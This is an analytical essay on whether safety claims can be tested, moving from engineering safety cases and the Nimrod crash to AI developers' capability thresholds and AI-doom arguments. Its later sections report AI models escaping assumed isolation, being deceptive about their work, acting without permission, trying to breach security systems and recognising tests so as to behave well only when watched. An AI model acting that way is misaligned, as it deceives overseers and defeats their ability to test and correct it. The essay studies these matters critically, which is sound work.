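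Adding a separate safety mechanism also means that no single part has to be extraordinarily reliable. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, engineers following the guidelines for British nuclear power stations were never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that figure with 30,000 simulated emergencies.

Operating limits keep a system in conditions where there is evidence that it is safe, and regulators can relax them as the evidence grows. For decades, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985, after jet engines had built up a good record, regulators began to allow 120 minutes, and later 180.

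Incident reporting continues the test after people start using the system. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of missing the harm. Once a million people have taken it, about 100 will have been harmed, and doctors may notice the pattern if they have somewhere to report cases. Near misses are also worth reporting because they are more common than accidents. Kalra and Paddock similarly suggest pilot schemes for driverless cars, with regulations that change as the results come in.

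None of this evidence measures a failure rate of one in a billion hours, and some standards acknowledge this. Littlewood and Strigini quote the guidelines for aircraft software, which recommend good practice rather than a numerical limit on software errors because no available method gives enough confidence in the numbers. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, also recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

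Littlewood and Strigini think, unlike some engineers, that it makes sense to put a probability on mistakes in a design, because people who recommend different practices are disagreeing about which one makes accidents less likely. They would like more data to settle such disagreements, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, which nobody systematically records.

### Safety cases

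To combine all this evidence, engineers in many industries write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. Some AI developers now write them for their models. The National Academies recommend a similar approach to critical software in the United States, with explicit claims about what the software will do and more prominence for assumptions about its environment.

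A safety case has a claim, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step. A good one also lists defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. A very short safety case for the robot might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the marked aisles, on a dry floor and at up to one metre per second, the robot causes an injury that needs medical treatment less than once per million encounters with people |
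| Argument | An injury requires both the scanner and the bumper to fail, and they fail independently |
| Evidence | The scanner stopped the robot in all 3,000 test encounters. The bumper cut the power in all 3,000 test collisions. The two have separate batteries |
| Defeaters | Dust might cover the scanner. Staff might tape over the bumper to stop false alarms. A person crouching might be harder to detect than the test dummy |

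The team has to answer each defeater with more evidence, a better design or a narrower claim. If the scanner can't see someone who is crouching, the team could lower it and repeat the tests, or keep the robot out of aisles where people are filling the bottom shelves. Someone who doubts the claim can see which step to challenge. Much of the case can also be shown false before anyone gets hurt, since one failed stop in a repeat of the tests would count against the evidence.

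Some doubt about the argument always remains. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, hold that engineers can rarely be certain of a claim about safety, and they try to take that uncertainty into account formally. A simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a shutdown system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, but has no idea how bad it is if she is wrong. In the worst case it would then fail every time, so her probability that it fails on the next demand could be as high as

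0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01.

That is 1,000 times her original figure. To lower it, she should reduce the 1% doubt, because making the system's calculated reliability ten times better would hardly change the result.

### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson criticized safety cases in 2011 because people arguing that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. She thought engineers should try to show that a system is *unsafe*, because people tend to notice evidence for what they already believe and overlook evidence against it.

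The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol plane. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the plane with the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, called this safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. It left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified", and its assessment of the hazard that probably destroyed the plane was wrong. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He said this assumption turned the work into a paperwork exercise.

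The clean record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Engineers added air-to-air refuelling to the Nimrod in 1982, during the Falklands War, so earlier flights could not have revealed a leak during refuelling.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that this one was simply bad, and Haddon-Cave didn't recommend abolishing safety cases. He wanted them shorter and easier to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about what could go wrong. The usual alternative, checking that engineers have followed a list of approved practices, doesn't remove the bias either, because a manager who believes a plane is safe can tick boxes as carelessly as he can write an argument. A written argument at least lets other people find the mistake, though the review did so only after the accident.

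The reply is persuasive as a defence of good safety cases, but it doesn't show that companies will write good ones. Listing defeaters helps only if the list includes the right ones, and people who want to finish a project have a reason not to look hard for them. An independent reviewer whose job is to find flaws has a better incentive, provided the company can't choose a lenient one.

Companies could also test their reviewers by planting flaws in a safety case, as software engineers sometimes plant known faults in a program to see how many the testers find. Suppose a company plants 20 flaws, and the reviewers find 15 of them along with six real ones. If the real flaws are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the reviewers have found about three quarters of them, so there are probably about eight in total, with two still to find. If the real flaws are harder to find, as they may well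 be, more than two remain.

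## Whether AI developers' safety claims and their critics' warnings can fail

Companies that train the most capable AI models publish claims about how dangerous each model is, and some critics warn that such models will eventually kill everyone. Either kind of claim could be impossible to disprove, like the promise that a robot is safe "when used correctly", since any injury can be blamed on incorrect use. Four questions help determine whether a claim has this problem.

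- What observation would show that the claim is false?
- Did the claimant say so beforehand?
- Who is able to make the observation?
- What would the claimant then have to do?

The fourth question matters because developers attach promises to some of their claims. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or stop. A company that says its model is below a threshold can carry on as before, so it has a reason to want the claim to be true.

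### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. For hacking, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions.

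- Without human help, it can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

OpenAI first said publicly that GPT-6 Astra might be at this level on 7 August 2026, writing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. Eleven days later, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra did meet it.

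These statements have different logical forms. "Astra has not reached Critical" is a claim about the model, and anyone who showed Astra doing what the threshold describes would refute it. "We cannot rule out Critical" is a claim about OpenAI's evidence. It means the evidence does not establish that Astra lacks Critical capability, which could be true whether or not Astra has it. To refute this claim, someone would have to show that OpenAI's evidence had already excluded the capability. A company could truthfully make the same claim about any model it had never tested.

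Such a weak claim is useful if the company acts on it. Imagine 100 models, ten of which are Critical. Tests clear 70 of them, show that five are Critical, and leave 25 undecided, including the other five Critical ones. A company that acts only on proof would miss five dangerous models, while one that acts whenever it can't rule the capability out would catch all ten but also delay 20 harmless ones. OpenAI took the second course in August, when it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

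The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model is not Critical because the developer's tests have not shown that it is. The same reasoning would apply to a model that nobody has tested.

OpenAI had better evidence by September. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts also tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and in each it turned unknown flaws into a working attack.

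One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems. The ambiguity hardly matters here, because OpenAI chose the interpretation that required it to spend time and money. It would matter a good deal if a company found flaws in two systems and concluded that its model was below the threshold because two is not many.

OpenAI's other claim, that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, is harder to refute. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave no pass mark with the figure, so a reader can't tell whether 85% would have been a failure. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that an internal group advises on whether safeguards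 are sufficient and OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

### Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each release. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, contains four claims that differ a good deal in how they could fail. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

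| Claim about Opus 5.5 | What would refute it | Who could observe this | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic treats it as CB-1, able to give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Such people do no better with the model than without it | Researchers running controlled trials | Anthropic may be acting out of caution, in which case the claim is closer to "cannot rule out" |
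| It is not CB-2, because it can't replace the rare experts whom someone would need to develop a new weapon | The model does such an expert's work | Anthropic and testers it trusts | A full demonstration would be dangerous |
| AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's development | A lasting doubling that nothing else explains | Anthropic | Separating AI's contribution from other causes |
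| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is low | No single observation | Nobody directly | "Low" has no number |

Anthropic bases the CB-2 verdict partly on a comparison between Opus 5.5 and an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. But in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic held its judgement of that model "with some uncertainty". How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on the rule a company follows. A company that acted whenever it could not rule out a capability might already have treated Mythos 5.1 as CB-2.

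The claim about acceleration sets a numerical limit, but testing it requires an auxiliary assumption about how much of any speedup came from extra staff and chips. Suppose Anthropic's development became 2.4 times as fast over a year, and the company attributed a factor of 1.5 to extra staff and chips. AI would then account for a factor of 2.4/1.5 = 1.6, below the limit. If extra staff and chips explained only a factor of 1.1, AI would account for a factor of about 2.2, above the limit. An outsider who noticed Anthropic's models improving faster could not tell which attribution was right.

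METR (2026), an outside evaluator, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and gave the model five tasks to help judge whether it would "dramatically" speed up Anthropic's research or whether AI had already done so. METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic says the findings of external testing were consistent with its own. But METR did not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold, so its work did not test the twofold limit.

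Tests can also become too easy to support a claim that a model is below a threshold. A model that fails a test of research skills probably lacks them, but if it gets full marks, the developer needs other evidence that it is below the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi objected in February 2026 that Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out the next level of autonomous research ability and had relied on a survey of its employees. In *Claude Opus 5*, about a July release, thezvi complained that the tests of autonomy were still saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". Employees may well judge a model correctly, but they work for the company that wants to release it, and nobody else can repeat their judgement.

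Anthropic has at least revised its claim that misalignment risk is low in response to evidence. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the risk from a similar model as "very low". Over the summer, it emerged that AI agents under test had reached outside systems that their developers had assumed they were isolated from. Anthropic changed "very low" to "low" in its next risk report and cited the disclosures as the reason. That change in wording could mean a tenfold increase in risk, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, or only a doubling, from one in 200 to one in 100.

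Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its verdict into smaller claims, some of which are easier to test. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Testers could refute it by having a model do something harmful in secret and finding that the company's monitors regularly miss it.

Anthropic also claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Its four arguments draw on its experience with earlier models, its attempts to create badly behaved models on purpose, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger claim, but only if they don't share a flaw. If models could tell when they were being tested, the arguments from earlier models and from current tests might both fail.

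### What would count as breaking a promise

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Critics could have shown that Anthropic broke its old pledge by showing that it carried on without adequate safeguards. Under the new pledge, they would also have to show that Anthropic had a significant lead. "Significant" is vague, and the size of the lead depends on models that competitors may be keeping secret. Anthropic could defend the change by saying that a company under competitive pressure might not have kept the old promise anyway. If so, the new promise is more honest, though it is also harder to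 break.

Some of Anthropic's other commitments are easier to check. Under the new policy, Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, and it has a roadmap of planned safeguards. Anyone can see whether a report is late, but a company could publish every report on time and still be doing something dangerous.

Thresholds can change too. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new weapons, so anyone comparing a spring verdict with an autumn one has to check that both refer to the same threshold.

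According to The Decoder, OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as doing so doesn't increase the overall risk. OpenAI could therefore relax a safeguard without breaking its promise, and the dispute would be about whether the overall risk had gone up.

### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how developers should write safety cases for the most capable AI systems. OpenAI described its own approach in a 29 September post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because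 each new level of capability brings new complexity.

OpenAI's guidelines are aspirations, so nobody can break them. They also cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success, and leave out what happens once people start using the model. An auditor could still check some of the recommendations for reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI recommends that developers store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, and that the software that grades a model not have access to its step-by-step reasoning.

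OpenAI's rule for its own monitoring is better still. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, they halt the process that triggered it. The rule states the observation, the deadline and the consequence in advance. Like "cannot rule out", it doesn't require staff to prove that anything is wrong before they stop. Outsiders can't see whether staff follow the rule, but an auditor could check if the records were unalterable.

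When OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026, it had already introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. It wrote that the summer's events had shown why it should not rely on isolation alone. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. This is a fairly severe test, because many capable attempts would probably find a gap in the system. A single message to the outside world would refute the claim that a model is cut off. But OpenAI's own advisory group and a board committee review the decisions, so the people judging them are still inside the organisation.

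OpenAI withdrew the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without permission. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The episode is good evidence that a bad test result can change OpenAI's release plans, even though the public didn't know beforehand which result would be bad enough.

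OpenAI's more recent proposal for industry-wide capability limits, based on perplexity, has a problem with the third question. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories will find it hard to compare their figures, and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

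### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

An experiment on AI and biology gives much clearer answers to the first three questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work that goes into making a virus.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one, with 77 people, could also use AI models. These were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other group had 76 people. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included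 irrelevant ones.

The trial had five tasks: measuring out tiny amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Before it began, Hong and colleagues registered their main question, which was how many people would complete the middle three tasks. The people who judged success did not know who had used AI, and the researchers fixed their analysis plan before they found out which group was which.

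Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with the models having cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results slightly favoured the models. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and more people completed the step with AI than without it in 21 of the 22.

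Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a preregistered result.

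In the participants' chats, the models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong DNA sequences, which may explain why AI didn't help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

A null result like this doesn't show that the models were safe. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had at most about a one in three chance of finding a significant difference. The trial was therefore a weak test of the claim that the models make no difference.

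A small effect could also matter if many people tried. At the rate of the group without AI, about 66 out of 1,000 beginners would complete the three core tasks. The statistical model estimates that AI multiplies this rate by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The expected number with AI would then be 87, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 155.

The trial also tested only beginners, over eight weeks, with models from mid-2025. Anthropic's decision to treat Opus 5.5 as CB-1 doesn't conflict with the trial's results, because that model is more than a year newer than those tested. The trial is evidence against the claim that the models of 2025 made beginners many times more successful, because Hong and colleagues think the results probably rule out an effect larger than 2.62. However, no company had promised to do anything in response to either outcome, so the fourth question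 has no answer for this trial.

### Models that recognise a test

People in a laboratory trial may try harder because they know they are taking part. AI models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, which is a bigger problem when the test measures whether they behave well.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real situations, and its developer runs 100 independent tests. If the model treats the tests like real situations, the probability that it passes them all is

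0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006.

A clean result would then be strong evidence against such a model. But suppose it recognises 90 of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other ten can reveal anything, and the probability of a clean result is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The same clean record is now about 100 times as likely, so it is much weaker evidence of good behaviour. If the model recognised every test, it would always pass.

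In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI recommends that developers measure how often this happens and set a level at which they stop.

OpenAI built tests that tempt a model to break into the surrounding security systems when its assigned task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests that simulated the original setting without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but it isn't enough to show whether Astra is better behaved or has learned to recognise this kind of test, since either could explain a score of zero. Comparing Astra's behaviour in tests with what OpenAI's monitors record in ordinary use would help, because the model has less reason to suspect a test in ordinary use.

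Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company tried to make its tests more realistic by adding longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but that its testing "still has limits".

### Warnings that everyone will die

The best-known warning about AI is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, built with methods like today's. They argue that training gives AIs strange preferences that only partly match what their developers wanted, and that once such AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

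Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that this theory makes no testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, and acknowledge that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They point out that millions of people use AI models every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is poor evidence, because companies trained the models to be friendly. Barnett et al. compare this reply to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office, which is possible but unreasonable to believe without specific evidence.

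The book's title is falsifiable, since one superintelligence that left people alive would refute it. But if the title is true, nobody will survive the test to record the result. Someone could refute the claim "this bottle contains poison" by drinking the contents and feeling fine, but having a chemist test a drop is safer. A warning of extinction likewise needs predictions that people can check before the disaster, and Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for them.

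Their cookie example is less convincing. We know from experience that colleagues almost never poison people, but we have no experience with superintelligence. The colleague also hasn't been trained for months to hand out cookies. Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect making Mayo's point about severe tests. A model trained to sound friendly would probably do so whatever its preferences were, so its friendliness is weak evidence of what it prefers. But they then need to describe some other observation that would count against their view.

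They do offer evidence for their theory in an online appendix, which lists cases of AI models blackmailing people, cheating on programming tasks, flattering users and praising Hitler. They say this is just what they would expect from "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that all these behaviours are human. If bad behaviour supports a theory and good behaviour doesn't count against it, no behaviour can show the theory to be false. However, Barnett and colleagues' alternative, "human drives", has the same fault, because people have done so many terrible things that almost anything a model does will have a human precedent.

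Some defenders of the warnings reply that a prediction can be tested only against a rival prediction. Years ago, people who warned about AI disagreed with those who thought human-level AI was centuries away, and events have tested that disagreement. Those who warn have no such disagreement with someone who expects the same advances and a good outcome, but that person's optimism is equally untested. This reply is fair, but someone who predicts exactly what will happen next runs a greater risk of being proved wrong than someone whose view fits any outcome.

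Another reply came from a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnett and colleagues' essay also appeared, who said it is unreasonable to count only empirical evidence and not arguments. Barnett and colleagues use an argument themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced humans with unexpected tastes, such as a liking for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this is a bad comparison because evolution can change only the genes, while training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like raising a child, who usually picks up the values of the surrounding culture. They may be right, but their comparison is an argument from analogy, as is Yudkowsky and Soares's.

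Many people express the danger from AI as a probability, known as P(doom). Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such figures with the work of John Graunt, a merchant who studied London's death records in 1662. He found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six, and anyone could repeat his calculation. A P(doom) of 20% may be a reasonable statement of someone's confidence, but it can't be corrected in the same way because nobody has records of other civilisations that built superintelligence.

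The fourth question is difficult for critics, because they have no product to withdraw if they are wrong. They can, however, bet money on their warnings. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Caplan paid at the start because Yudkowsky could not have collected his winnings if the world had ended.

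### Predictions about the years before

AI developers and their critics have both predicted what people should see before anyone builds superintelligence. Neither side has said clearly what would refute its predictions, so the third column of this table is only a reasonable interpretation of what would.

| Claim | Made by | What would count against it | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gives models preferences that only mostly coincide with being helpful | Yudkowsky and Soares | More capable models behave as intended in new settings, without new repairs | OpenAI found failures in a long-running model that its existing tests had missed |
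| Models end up much as their training would lead one to expect | Barnett and colleagues | Models keep doing what developers have trained them not to do | Astra never fell for traps that had caught Sol in 56% of tests |
| Developers will be able to notice problems and correct them as AI becomes harder to control | Barnett and colleagues | A serious problem stays hidden for a long time, or returns after developers fix it | GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, but OpenAI noticed before release |

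The evidence in the first row comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI let some of its staff use a model designed to work on a problem for a long time. When the model failed in ways nobody had seen before, OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the model behaved badly as soon as it was in an unfamiliar setting, while Barnett and colleagues could say that the company found the problem and fixed it, as makers of cars and planes do. Both descriptions are accurate, so the episode gives little reason to prefer one view over the other.

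A better test would need numbers that the two sides agreed on beforehand. For example, each could predict how often the next three leading models will try to get around security restrictions in tests that their developers have never seen. If Barnett and colleagues expected less than 5% and Yudkowsky and Soares more than 20%, the results could count against one of them.

Even a run of good results would not refute the book's main claim. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough. Similarly, the Nimrod's safe flights before it began refuelling in the air were poor evidence that it would be safe afterwards.

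Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp step. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar stage, with time to correct mistakes. The sudden appearance of dangerous abilities would count against their view, and Anthropic's August report lists sudden changes in capability as something its assessment might have missed. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking in February 2026 and designated Astra as Critical in September. It released other models in between, so the rise was gradual in one sense, but developers had only about seven months to learn from the earlier level.
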